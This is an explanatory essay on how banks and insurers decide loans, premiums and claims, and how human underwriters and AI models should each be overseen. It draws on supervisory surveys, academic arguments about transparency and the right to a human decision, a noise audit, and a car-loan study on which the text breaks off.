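# Oversight of Human and Machine Decisions in Lending and Insurance

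## How loans and insurance are decided today

Lenders decide whether to lend to an applicant, how much, and at what interest rate. Insurers decide whether to take on a risk, what premium to charge and, after a loss, whether to pay the claim. Both use the word underwriting for judging an applicant's risk and setting the terms. Before credit scoring spread in the second half of the twentieth century, staff did this work by reading files and meeting applicants. Software now handles much of the routine work for consumer loans and for personal policies such as motor and home insurance, while staff concentrate on large, unusual or disputed cases.

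### A consumer loan

Suppose an applicant asks a bank for £8,000 over three years to buy a car. (The figures are invented, but the order of events is typical.) She states her income, job, rent and existing debts on the application form. The bank adds a file from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from many lenders. Sometimes, with her consent, the bank also adds the transactions on her current account. Software checks her identity and looks for signs of fraud.

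A model then produces a score. Here, a model means a statistical or machine-learning method that turns data about a case into an estimate. The score is the estimated probability that she will default, or stop repaying. If that probability is 4% and a default on a loan of this size costs the bank £4,800 on average, the expected loss is 0.04 × £4,800, or £192.

The bank also applies policy rules, which hold whatever the score: the applicant must be an adult, must not be bankrupt, and must have enough income left after essential spending to pay the instalments. If she passes, the bank compares her probability of default with its cut-offs. This bank approves applicants below 6%, refuses those above 13%, and sends everyone in between to an underwriter. A referral is a handover like this one, from an automated process or a junior employee to someone with more authority. The underwriter might ask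 for payslips, or learn that the missed payments in the file date from a stay in hospital. If the underwriter then departs from the score's recommendation, the decision is called an override.

The bank also has to set an interest rate. The interest must cover the bank's own borrowing costs, its running costs, the £192 and a margin. Many lenders therefore sort approved applicants into bands by risk and charge the riskier bands more. An approved applicant can still pay too much if the model places them in too risky a band.

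### A policy and a claim

When the same applicant insures the car, the insurer asks about her age, address, vehicle, mileage and past claims. Its pricing models estimate how often drivers like her claim and how much an average claim costs. With 0.08 claims a year at £3,500 each, the expected cost is £280, to which the insurer adds expenses, tax and profit. The insurer declines some risks under its acceptance rules, perhaps a heavily modified car, and refers others to an underwriter. A factory or a ship goes to an underwriter from the start, because the insurer has few comparable cases on which to base an estimate. That underwriter has a written limit on what he or she may accept alone.

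Eight months later another driver hits her car, and she sends in photographs and a description. A claims handler, or software, checks that the policy was in force, that it covers this kind of event and that she kept to its conditions. A fraud model compares the claim with past suspicious ones. Someone estimates the cost of repair. If the claim is small and has no warning signs, the insurer may pay it without any employee reading it. A large claim usually goes to a loss adjuster, a specialist who investigates the cause and value of a loss. The insurer then pays in full, pays in part or refuses. Her riskiness as a customer mostly no longer matters, because the insurer has already sold her the policy and now has to work out what it must pay under the contract.

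### Four ways of deciding

Expert judgement is the oldest method. An underwriter, loan officer or claims handler reads the file and decides. Experts can use facts that standard forms don't cover and handle new kinds of cases, but they are slow, and two experts may disagree about the same file.

Fixed rules are conditions written in advance, such as "refer any loan above £25,000". The same file always gets the same answer, and anyone can read the rule and see why. The drawback is that nothing outside the rule counts, so an applicant whose income is £1 below the minimum fails along with one who is thousands of pounds below it.

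Statistical and machine-learning models come from past cases. A developer takes many old loans with known outcomes and fits a formula that separates the loans that borrowers repaid from the ones on which they defaulted. The classic form is logistic regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here p is the probability of default, each x is a characteristic of the applicant (income, number of missed payments), and each b is a weight that the developer estimates from the old loans. Newer methods repeatedly split applicants into groups, as a decision tree does, and combine the results of many trees. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) drew on workshops that European banking supervisors held with 13 banks that year. These banks relied mainly on tree-based models for credit scoring and used neural networks mostly to detect fraud. None let a model keep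 learning after deployment. All these methods produce an estimate, and people at the bank still have to choose the cut-off that turns it into a yes or a no.

Generative AI produces text, such as a summary of a company's accounts or a draft loan proposal. Agentic AI carries out a sequence of tasks across several computer systems with little human intervention. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026), an article for lending lawyers, distinguishes the risks by type of AI. Predictive models raise questions of validation, bias and explanation. Generative tools add the risks of invented facts and untraceable sources, and agents add the question of what they may do and when they must stop. According to *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the European Central Bank's slides on the same 13 banks, none reported using generative AI for scoring itself. The banks gave development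 time, cost and trustworthiness as reasons.

The car loan combined rules and a model, and would have involved an expert if the bank had referred it. A large corporate loan can involve all four methods. Such loans normally go to a credit committee, a group of senior staff who read a memorandum on the borrower, question the banker who proposes the loan, and vote. Legal 500 describes how AI can become part of this process without anyone having decided that it should. A bank buys a tool to copy borrowers' accounts into a standard template. The tool later begins to flag how close a borrower is to breaching the conditions of its loan, and then to draft parts of the memorandum. Managers come to rely on its alerts and risk ratings start to change with its output, but nobody updates the credit policy or the bank's inventory of models.

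The committee's vote is formally pure expert judgement, but a model may have supplied the risk rating in the file its members read, and a generative tool may have drafted the narrative. If the draft leaves out a lawsuit, nothing in the text will alert them. This scenario is a lawyer's illustration, not a documented case from a named bank, so it doesn't show how common such reliance on machine-produced material is. It is compatible with what the ECB heard, since a bank can keep generative AI out of its scoring and still use it to draft memoranda.

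### Two errors and who pays for them

Every method makes two kinds of mistake: refusing a good risk and accepting a bad one. A lender can reduce one by moving its cut-off, but only by increasing the other. The cut-off that maximises profit follows from what each mistake costs. Let G be the bank's gain on a loan that the borrower repays and L its loss on a default. Lending breaks even when (1 − p) × G = p × L, which gives

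p = G / (G + L)

If the bank earns £700 on a good £8,000 loan and loses £4,800 on a bad one, the refusal threshold is a default risk of 700 / 5,500, or about 13%, as in the example above. One default wipes out the gain on about seven good loans, so the bank sensibly turns away people who will probably repay. Of every 100 applicants right at the threshold, about 87 would repay.

For the bank, each of those 87 is a lost £700. The applicant may have to go without a car, and perhaps without a way of getting to work, or take a more expensive loan elsewhere. The formula does not include these harms. The bank also never learns of its mistake, because an applicant it refused has no chance to repay. Bad loans, by contrast, show up in the accounts. Shareholders bear the loss first, other borrowers may pay for it through higher rates, and in the extreme case depositors lose money. Todd Wilcox, the chief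 executive of HSBC Egypt, told a forum how hard it would be to explain to depositors that the bank had failed on an AI model's judgement, the business news outlet EnterpriseAM reported. A wrong approval also harms the borrower who defaults, through debt collection and a damaged credit record.

Charging too little to insure a bad risk costs the insurer and, through later premiums, its other customers. If insurers wrongly refuse someone, that person may be unable to drive legally or get a mortgage. The imbalance is sharper with claims, because paying an invalid claim spreads a small cost over many policyholders, while refusing a valid one leaves one household with the whole loss just after a fire or accident.

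The cost of making each decision does much to explain where automation has gone furthest. EnterpriseAM cites a World Bank Group note that found that reviewing each personal or small-business loan by hand can use up much of what the lender earns on it. An hour of an underwriter's time matters little on a £20 million facility but a good deal on a loan that earns £700.

### The three lines of defence

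Banks and insurers divide the work of controlling these errors among three groups, which the industry calls the three lines of defence.

The loan officers, underwriters and claims handlers who make the decisions form the first line of oversight, together with their managers. They are responsible for the risk and are supposed to catch their own mistakes, for example by having a manager check a sample of files. The risk and compliance functions form the second line. They write or approve the credit policy, set limits, monitor results and challenge the first line when it departs from policy. Internal audit is the third line, and it examines whether the other two do what they claim to do. It reports to the board, usually through an audit committee, so that the managers it criticises cannot suppress its findings.

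If an underwriter keeps approving applicants whom the policy excludes, her manager should notice it in the files he samples. If he does not, the risk function should see unusually many overrides in its monthly figures. Internal audit would check whether anyone produced those figures and acted on them. Scoring models fit into the same structure. Their developers often work on the business side, a separate team in the risk function tests each model before use, and internal audit checks that the testing actually took place.

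This arrangement depends on the two later groups understanding what they are checking, which is not yet assured for AI. Nine of the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops had fully included AI risks in their existing risk management function. Some of the larger banks had also set up teams within the business to supply AI models to the whole bank. Singh and colleagues report that banks are still working to get their risk, compliance and audit functions to oversee AI adequately, and that further development may be needed. According to the ECB, nobody has yet measured how well the new arrangements work.

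### How far automation has gone by 2026

Most surveys count the firms that use AI for any purpose, which is a poor guide to how many loans or claims are processed without a person. In the euro area, over 85% of large supervised banks deploy AI, according to a speech by Pedro Machado of ECB Banking Supervision, summarised in iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026). Far fewer use it for credit scoring. Ten of the workshop banks did, and the ECB puts those ten at about 67% of the large banks that reported such systems in production, which implies roughly 15 in all. The ECB's 2024 data cover 110 large banks, so if both counts refer to the same year, about one large bank in seven used AI for credit scoring.

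People do not necessarily decide everything at the other six. Singh and colleagues note that it is unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI under the EU's AI Act, so a bank that has approved small loans automatically for years with a conventional scorecard may be missing from the AI figures. At the workshop banks, AI supported human credit decisions, except on small retail loans. The ECB's slides say in one place that these are "sometimes" automated and in another that they "often" are, so the evidence doesn't show precisely how common this is. The banks were also describing their own practices, and some stretched the term "human in the loop" to cover an employee who merely explains the decision to customers who ask.

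In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms used AI, compared with 75% in 2024. Some 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to take actions such as approving customer outcomes, executing trades or initiating payments. This last figure is the most relevant to lending and insurance decisions. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the detailed answers come from 105 firms and describe those firms, not the sector, and that changes in respondents and questions weaken the comparison with 2024. The Stack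 reported that in the previous survey 2% of AI use cases involved fully autonomous decisions and a further 55% involved some automated decision-making. That 2% counts use cases, while the 2% in the 2026 survey counts firms, so the matching figures are not evidence that autonomy has stayed the same.

Worldwide figures are higher but count adoption more loosely. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 81% of the financial firms surveyed were adopting AI at some level. For credit risk modelling with AI, 54% were at the pilot stage or beyond, though a pilot may not decide anything about real customers. Just over half (52%) were adopting agentic AI, but more than half of those were still piloting it, and four of the five most common uses of AI were in the back office. In the United States, federal examiners now ask banks to map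 their use of AI in lending and describe the human oversight of it, according to a Reuters report cited in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026).

The most recent supervisory figures on insurance cover generative AI but not older statistical pricing. The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) found that nearly two-thirds of the 347 insurers surveyed in 25 countries used the technology, most still at the proof-of-concept stage. About 64% of the uses were internal, such as extracting data from documents, and 36% were customer-facing, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) used a broader definition of AI and found that 95% of responding insurers used it, the highest share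 in any part of the financial sector. Neither adoption figure measures how many policies or claims insurers decide without human involvement.

Vendors' figures should be considered separately. Finastra, which sells software to banks, reports that 99% of UK financial firms use AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector’s ‘connective tissue’*. The supervisors' survey found 86%. Synapse Analytics, which sells credit-decision software, told EnterpriseAM that its clients approve up to five times more customers than before, with 40% fewer bad loans. The comparison was reported without a control group, and Synapse's chief executive attributes the extra approvals to clients processing far more applications. Klivvr, a fintech mentioned in the same article, expects soon to let AI agents make underwriting decisions without human approval, which is a more ambitious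 plan than most British firms reported to their supervisors.

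## The claim that people and machines both need oversight

The three lines of defence cover a lender's staff and its models alike. The reasoning behind this runs roughly as follows:

1. The harm of a wrong decision does not depend on who or what made it.
2. People and models both make mistakes, in ways that are already known.
3. Neither reliably detects its own mistakes.

Conclusion: both need a check from outside.

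Hardly anyone would reject the claim that people and machines both need oversight. But it doesn't specify what kind of oversight each needs, or how much, so two people can accept it and still disagree about most of what a bank should do.

### Testing the premises

If an insurer refuses a valid fire claim, the household pays for the repairs whether a claims handler misread the policy or a fraud model produced a bad score. The premise that bad decisions do the same harm whether people or machines make them is hard to deny for money, housing and access to credit, but less secure for other harms. A loan officer who turns an applicant away out of contempt for her accent also insults her. A machine's refusal may involve a different wrong, if people are entitled to be judged by another person (a view discussed below).

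The weak part of the second premise is "already known". Favouritism and inconsistency among loan officers are old problems, and lenders have decades of experience with scorecards but far less with generative and agentic systems. An unfamiliar system needs checking more, but it is harder to say what the checker should look for. Human and machine errors are also linked. The reinsurer Swiss Re warns in *Algorithms are only human too* that algorithms pick up flaws from the human judgements developers train them on, and that relying on opaque underwriting tools may reinforce bias.

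*AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) argues against people who conclude from human error that machines are bound to be an improvement. It objects that this conclusion ignores the complexity of both human and machine decisions, and that judging people involves special emotional and moral considerations. The objection does not apply to the claim that both need oversight, which does not imply that one should replace the other.

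Loan officers and models both have trouble detecting their own errors. An officer may not know what swayed him, and an applicant he wrongly refused gets no chance to prove him wrong by repaying. If a credit bureau has mixed up two people with the same name, a model calculates a probability of default from the wrong person's debts, and the result looks like any other score. An officer in doubt can ask a colleague, and developers can make a system refer cases unlike any in its training data, but these measures only help with errors that somebody suspects or has foreseen.

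Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs something more: the check must find errors, and it must be worth its cost. Let e be the share of decisions that are wrong, d the share of those errors that a check finds and corrects, and h the harm each one does. Leaving aside good decisions that the checker spoils, a check that costs c per decision is worthwhile if

e × d × h > c

Suppose 5% of a bank's lending decisions are wrongful refusals, each costing the bank £700 in lost profit, and a review catches 40% of them. The review is then worth £14 a file to the bank, which will not pay for it if it costs £30. If each wrongful refusal also costs the applicant £2,000, the same review prevents £54 of combined losses per file. This suggests that a lender that counts only its own losses will check too little, though it doesn't show that every decision needs a check.

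The phrase "from outside" also needs care, because the reviewer should be someone who tends to make different mistakes from the original decision-maker. A reviewer who works from the same faulty credit file will miss nearly all the errors it causes, even if he appears independent on the organisation chart.

### Three readings

"Both need oversight" could mean at least three things:

- **Same controls.** Any procedure that applies to an underwriter applies to a model, and the reverse.
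- **Same standard of outcome.** Both must keep within the same limits on, say, wrongful refusals, losses and unjustified differences between groups, by whatever means.
- **Fitted controls.** Each gets the checks that suit the ways in which it goes wrong.

The claim that people and models both need oversight does not support using the same controls for both. It does not imply that they fail in the same way, and many controls work for only one of them. A bank can run a new model on 50,000 old loan files overnight, while an underwriter would need more than a decade to review them at half an hour each. Asking about family ties to the applicant is a sensible check on an underwriter but does not apply to a scorecard.

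The premise about harm supports holding people and machines to the same standard for outcomes. If a wrongful refusal does the same damage whether a person or a machine makes it, it is hard to see why a lender should tolerate more of them from one than from the other. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of this sort, which would flag hiring decisions that favour one group over similarly qualified members of another, whether a person or an algorithm made them and regardless of intention.

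A common standard is hard to apply to people and machines, even if someone can establish which decisions were wrong. Suppose an officer decides 200 cases a year and has a true error rate of 10%. By chance alone, the officer's observed error rate in one year could easily be anywhere from 6% to 14%. For a model with the same true error rate and 20,000 cases, the range is about 9.6% to 10.4%. If the limit were 8%, the bank would soon know that the model had exceeded it, but might need years to know that the officer had. It would have to judge officers as a group, or examine how they reach their decisions as well as the results.

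This is a reason for fitted controls, and the premise about error gives another, because people and models tend to err differently. The most defensible version of the principle combines the two readings by setting the same limit on harm for people and models but using different controls to keep each within it. The limit should be a maximum, so a lender that could cheaply halve a model's errors should do so even if its officers do no better than the model does now.

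### Repeated errors and accountability

One objection to treating people and models alike is that a model repeats its mistake in every similar case. Suppose 1,000 creditworthy self-employed people apply to a lender each year, and 50 officers handle 20 of them each. Each officer has an independent 10% chance of misunderstanding self-employed accounts and refusing all 20. On average the lender wrongly refuses 100 people, and the chance that it refuses 200 or more is about 2.5%. If one model with a 10% chance of the same fault replaces the officers, the average is still 100, but there is a 90% chance that the lender wrongly refuses nobody and a 10% chance that it refuses all 1,000.

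Real officers fall somewhere in between, because they attend the same training and follow the same manual. An applicant refused by one lender can try another, though this helps little if both use the same model.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, doubt that scale sets machines apart. A supreme court also decides for millions of people, and they think the stakes should determine how strict the scrutiny is, whoever decides. This seems right, and the lending equivalent of the court is the manager who sets the cut-off for a whole bank. But scale also changes which controls work. One good test can find the fault in the model and one correction can remove it for everybody, whereas someone has to find the five or so officers out of 50 who have misunderstood. The objection therefore supports testing models before launch but does little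 to justify leaving officers unchecked.

Another objection is that a lender can question, discipline or dismiss an officer, but not software. Zerilli and colleagues reply that penalties exist because people's motives can lead them astray, and that machines need no such incentives. This answers only part of the objection, because penalties also give the injured person somebody who must answer for the mistake, and the people behind a model do have motives. A vendor wants to sell it, and a manager may want more loans. They can be as accountable as an officer, but only if the lender has recorded who chose the model, who set the cut-off and who approved the model's use. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that regulating whole systems is not enough, and that individuals should have a right to contest AI decisions, including loan decisions.

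An officer can give reasons for a decision, though he may have made them up afterwards. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms as discrimination detectors*, point out that algorithms require far more specificity than human decision-making usually allows, which makes them easier to probe. An investigator can change an applicant's postcode and run the model again to see whether the answer changes, but cannot make an officer forget the applicant and decide afresh. Kleinberg and colleagues also say that algorithms, as organisations apply them today, can increase the risk of discrimination. Investigators can test a model in this way only if the lender keeps the model and its data and gives them access.

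### A claim to be judged by a person

*Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) argues that even when a machine is right, its decision can fail to show "recognition respect", the respect that people are entitled to simply as moral agents. On this view, someone sentenced to life in prison, or denied insurance coverage for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what it means for that particular life. Having a person sign off on the machine's decision may not be enough, since people who can override a machine are under pressure not to.

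If this is correct, no error rate, however low, would make full automation acceptable in such cases. It is less clear how far the argument applies to ordinary finance. Susienka limits it to high-stakes decisions and bases it mainly on relationships that carry special duties, such as that of doctor and patient. A stranger who asks a bank for a car loan has no such relationship with it. A policyholder whose house has burned down has a better case, because she has a contract with the insurer and has paid premiums on the understanding that it would help her. The argument therefore seems stronger for large claims than for most loan applications.

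Others base the claim on equality between judge and judged. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that those who judge should be open to judgement, as jurors are. A loan officer, unlike a model, may one day need a mortgage. In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023), Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that role-reversal serves further ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve in other ways. Both articles are about courts and democratic government, so they apply to a private lender only by analogy.

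European law already contains a limited right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts certain decisions made without human involvement. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examined the possible justifications for such a right. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he found each inadequate and preferred a right to better decisions, whether made by people or machines. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has neither ensured accuracy nor protected dignity, and calls for other legal mechanisms that foster human agency.

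*How AI Can Learn From the Law* proposes a cheaper compromise, in which the machine decides first and human experts are brought in only on appeal. This would give a human decision to people who ask for one, but it wouldn't help those who don't know they can appeal or are too ill or busy to do so.

Whether people have a right to a human decision is a separate question from oversight, and the argument about error cannot settle it.

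### Is there a double standard on transparency?

Zerilli and colleagues, who write mainly about transparency, think critics ask too much of algorithms because those critics overrate how transparent people are. An underwriter's stated reasons do not record what went on in his brain. They quote a researcher's remark that a human credit checker is likelier to lend to a well-groomed young applicant than to a dishevelled one. The remark describes a motive that no underwriter would put in the file, though it is not a measurement.

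The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three levels of explanation for behaviour. A physical explanation refers to physics and chemistry, and a design explanation to how a system's parts work together to produce what it does. An intentional explanation refers to beliefs and aims, as in "she refused him because she thought his income was unstable". One argument is that since applicants accept intentional explanations from people, they should accept something equivalent from machines. For example, a motor insurer might tell a customer that she would have qualified for the cheapest price band had she done no more than 10% of her driving at night.

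Bonezzi (2022) reports three experiments suggesting that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young's (2022) summary for the British Psychological Society, the researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. This explanation doesn't settle whether the double standard is justified.

The philosophers Günther and Kasirzadeh think it is often justified to demand more transparency from algorithms than from people. They discuss the crash of a Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. A stability system relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the system pushed the aircraft's nose down. Saying that the system "believed" the aircraft was climbing explains little. The useful explanation is in the design, which engineers could have made more robust. Engineers can inspect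 and change software far more easily than anyone can inspect or change a brain, so they bear more responsibility for how it behaves.

Günther and Kasirzadeh add that some neural networks depend on internal quantities with no counterpart in ordinary language, such as an arithmetic combination of the colours of several pixels. Explaining these networks' outputs in terms of reasons misdescribes the calculation, and a simplified explanation may mislead.

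Hill (2024), in *Against the double standard argument in AI ethics*, grants that machines may be as transparent as people but argues that their opacity conceals different things. Human thinking evolved slowly and works in much the same way in everybody. AI systems change fast and come from many designs and data sets, so they could discriminate, and hide it, in new ways. Hill would be just as strict with people who varied that much and that quickly, and therefore denies that being stricter with AI is a double standard.

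Much of the disagreement arises because different people need different explanations. A refused applicant needs the main reasons and some idea of what would change the result, and there is little reason to demand more of this from a model than from an underwriter. A validator, whose job is to find faults, should also ask for the model's design, because it is available. An underwriter has no comparable design to inspect, so the bank has to examine samples of his decisions instead.

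The worry about meaningless internal quantities hardly arises with logistic regression, where every input has a name and a weight. It is more serious for neural networks, which the banks in the ECB's workshops used mostly to detect fraud. Hill's point about unfamiliarity applies most strongly to the newest tools and should weaken as lenders gain experience with them.

### Only if better than people

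Some researchers on human–machine systems want a stricter condition for high-stakes decisions. They think that, with few exceptions, nobody should use an algorithmic tool for these decisions unless it is significantly better than people at the task. Their reason is that people, experts as much as novices, stop closely watching a system that is right most of the time, so nobody can rely on a human supervisor to make a fairly good system safe. A plainly mediocre tool is less dangerous in this respect because its users keep checking it. Where software does only part of a task better than people, these researchers would automate that part and leave people with real work on the rest.

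This is a sensible warning against counting a nominal supervisor as a safeguard, but it needs more detail to serve as a test for lending. In an invented example, loan officers make wrong decisions on 10% of 10,000 applications, or 1,000 in all, and their error rate is the same for every group. A model is wrong on 7% of the 9,000 applicants with long credit histories and 20% of the 1,000 with short ones. It makes fewer errors overall (630 + 200 = 830), but its error rate for people with short histories is twice the officers' rate. A lender has to say whether "better" means better on average or better for each group, and how it weighs wrongful refusals against bad loans. It also has to choose whether to compare the model with the average officer or the best one.

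The condition also covers only when a lender may introduce a model, not when it should stop relying on officers who do worse than one. A common standard of outcome raises both questions. Even a model that passes the test would need oversight, since the one in the example still makes 830 mistakes.

### Hard cases

A loan officer who refuses every applicant whose income is below a fixed minimum makes decisions much as a program would. If the minimum is badly chosen, every applicant just below it suffers, and she can only cite the rule when one of them asks why. Controls designed for human discretion, such as comparing her with her colleagues, will show perfect consistency and miss the problem. The bank should test the rule on past cases, as it would test a model, and hold whoever wrote it responsible. It still needs to check a few of her files for slips such as a misread payslip. Her case also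 raises doubts about the idea of a right to a human decision, since the applicant has technically had one.

A model that copies one loan officer predicts whether she would have approved an applicant, rather than whether the applicant would have repaid. Its answers don't vary with her mood, but they reproduce any consistent prejudice in her past decisions. If she wrongly refuses one in ten creditworthy self-employed applicants and sees 200 a year, she harms 20 people. Across 20,000 such applicants, a faithful copy harms 2,000. A test of how often the model agrees with her would produce an excellent score without detecting these errors. The bank cannot treat the officer's experience as proof that her original judgements were sound. It has to review her record and, where it can, compare the model's output with actual repayments.

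In the third case, a credit committee signs a memorandum that a generative tool has written. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), published on the Australian public-law blog AUSPUBLAW, discusses a similar arrangement that Nevada planned for disputed unemployment benefits. An AI tool would draft a recommendation from hearing transcripts and documents, and a human referee would sign or revise it. The stated aim was to cut the ruling process from three hours to five minutes. If the referee disagreed with the tool, the state agency would investigate the discrepancy, which would give a busy referee a reason to sign. This was a plan, so it doesn't show how referees behave in practice.

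A credit committee has more members than the single referee that Nevada required, but the extra members help little if they all rely on the same memorandum. If it leaves out a lawsuit, five votes based on it are not independent checks. The committee still passes under the same-controls reading because it had a quorum, asked questions and kept minutes. Fitted controls would start with how the memorandum was prepared. Someone other than the banker who proposes the loan would compare it with the borrower's accounts and court records before the meeting, and the bank could occasionally plant an omission in a practice file to see whether members notice.

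The drafting tool and the loan committee need oversight together. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in criminal justice, similarly treats the performance of the tools, the biases of judges and the way judges use the tools as connected questions. If a bank tests its drafting tool and trains its committee but never checks what the committee does with a bad draft, it has not overseen the step that decides the loan.

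## Bias and inconsistency in human and machine judgement

Lenders and insurers need to know what errors underwriters and models make so that they can choose suitable checks for each. Errors of judgement take two forms, bias and noise. Bias is the average error. Underwriters who charge 5% too much on average are biased upwards, even if some of them charge too little. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions that should be the same. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave the example of several people estimating how long a kitchen project will take. Their average error is the bias, and the spread of their estimates is the noise.

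Noise can arise between people or within one person, as when a loan officer decides the same file differently on Monday and on Friday. *Noise*, an article in the Harvard Business Review, reports that professionals often contradict their own earlier judgements when they see the same data again.

A short calculation connects bias and noise. Suppose the right premium for a policy is t and underwriters quote m on average, so that their bias is b = m − t. A single quote misses t by b + d, where d is the distance of that quote from the average quote. The square of this error is b² + 2bd + d². Over many quotes the distances d average out to zero, so the middle term disappears. The average of d² is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. This leaves

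mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where noise is the standard deviation of the quotes. Squaring makes one error of 3,000 count as much as nine errors of 1,000, which is reasonable where large errors do disproportionate harm. An average bias of zero can still hide overcharging of one group and undercharging of another, which is one reason for separate tests for differences by race or sex.

Bias is harder to measure than noise. To measure bias, an insurer has to know the right premium, which may become clear only after years of claims. The insurer can measure noise straight away, because if two underwriters quote 8,000 and 12,000 for the same risk, at least one is wrong.

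### The noise audit

A noise audit gives the same cases to many people and measures how far their answers differ. For premiums it works like this:

1. Specialists write several realistic cases of the kind that the underwriters handle every day.
2. Executives say how far apart they expect two underwriters to be.
3. Each underwriter prices every case alone, from the same file.
4. For each pair of underwriters, the auditor divides the difference between their premiums by the average of the two.
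5. The auditor reports the median of these percentages.

Kahneman ran an audit of this sort in 2015 with 48 underwriters at a large insurer, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise*. The cases were expensive. Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019) quotes him as saying that the cases involved insuring financial firms against fraud and that the underwriters specialised in such risks.

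strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports that the median difference between underwriters' quotes was 55%. Two quotes differ by that much if, for example, one is 7,250 and the other 12,750. Among the insurer's claims adjusters, who decided what to pay on identical claims, the median difference was 43%. The insurer's executives had expected about 10%, Kahneman told Contagious in *Expert Perspectives*. He and his co-authors, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, later asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they would expect in expert judgements, and the median answer was again 10%.

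Kahneman, quoted by UBS, regards this as unfair as well as expensive, because a customer's premium should not depend on who the underwriter is. But the audit covered only specialised risks at one insurer, and a figure for fraud cover at financial firms doesn't apply to motor policies or small loans, where staff follow tighter rules. The audit also did not measure bias, because nobody established the right premiums. Underwriters might normally ask a colleague or look up last year's policy, so testing them alone could overstate the noise in customers' premiums. On the other hand, people who know they are taking part in an exercise may be more careful than usual.

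If several underwriters price the same cases and one sets higher premiums than the others on nearly every case, her manager can talk to her about it. If their average premiums are similar but they rank the cases differently, they disagree about what makes a risk bad, and the insurer may need a clearer guideline. To measure how consistent one underwriter is, the auditor can put the same case into her work again some months later, with the names changed.

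### One policy and a thousand policies

Suppose the right premium for a certain type of policy is 10,000. Underwriters quote 10,500 on average, with a standard deviation of 3,000, while a model quotes 11,000 every time. (The figures are invented. If the quotes follow a bell curve, two of these underwriters would typically differ by about 27%, roughly half of what Kahneman found.)

| | Underwriters | Model |
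|---|---|---|
| Bias | 500 | 1,000 |
| Noise | 3,000 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 500² + 3,000² = 9.25 million | 1,000² = 1 million |
| Expected overcharge on 1,000 policies | 0.5 million | 1 million |

On a single policy, the model is usually much closer to the correct premium, although its bias is twice as large. Over 1,000 policies, the underwriters' total is closer because their high and low quotes largely cancel, leaving mainly their smaller bias. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of their total is 3,000 × √1,000, or about 95,000, so they will nearly always overcharge by between 0.3 and 0.7 million in total, compared with exactly 1 million for the model.

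Whether pricing errors cancel out depends heavily on whether they are independent. If one underwriter who habitually quotes 2,000 too much prices all 1,000 policies, her errors add up to 2 million.

Overcharges and undercharges offset each other in the insurer's accounts, but customers who pay too much don't benefit from others paying too little. About 43% of the underwriters' customers pay more than the model would have charged them, and another 43% pay less than the right premium.

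Even for the insurer, pricing errors cancel out only if every customer accepts the quote, so noise that looks harmless on average can be expensive in a competitive market. Suppose customers can buy the same cover elsewhere for 11,000 and accept only a lower quote. The insurer then sells to about 57% of them, at an average premium of roughly 8,400. Because it loses customers it overcharged, it can't make up for those it undercharged, and it ends up about 0.9 million short on 1,000 quotes.

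Averaging several underwriters' independent quotes reduces the error caused by inconsistency. With n underwriters per policy, the mean squared error falls to 250,000 + 9,000,000 / n, so matching the model takes twelve underwriters, more than any insurer would pay for on an ordinary policy. Subtracting 1,000 from every model quote would remove the model's error, but someone has to discover the error first. Because the model's quotes are consistent with one another, the insurer has no sign of it until the claims come in.

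### Car loans underwritten by people and by software

Real comparisons of human and machine decisions seldom have a known right answer, so researchers usually measure defaults and profit. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) is the strongest study of this kind. It examines a large American car-loan company that introduced automated underwriting alongside its human underwriters in 2013. Each application had a 50% chance of going to the software and otherwise went to a human underwriter. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to some 140,000 loans.

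The human underwriters' loans had a profitability of 26.4%. The software's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative improvement of 10.2%, and its borrowers were 1.6 percentage points (a relative 6.8%) less likely to default. These figures imply that nearly a quarter of the underwriters' loans defaulted, so this was risky lending. On simple, low-risk loans, the underwriters and the software did about equally well.

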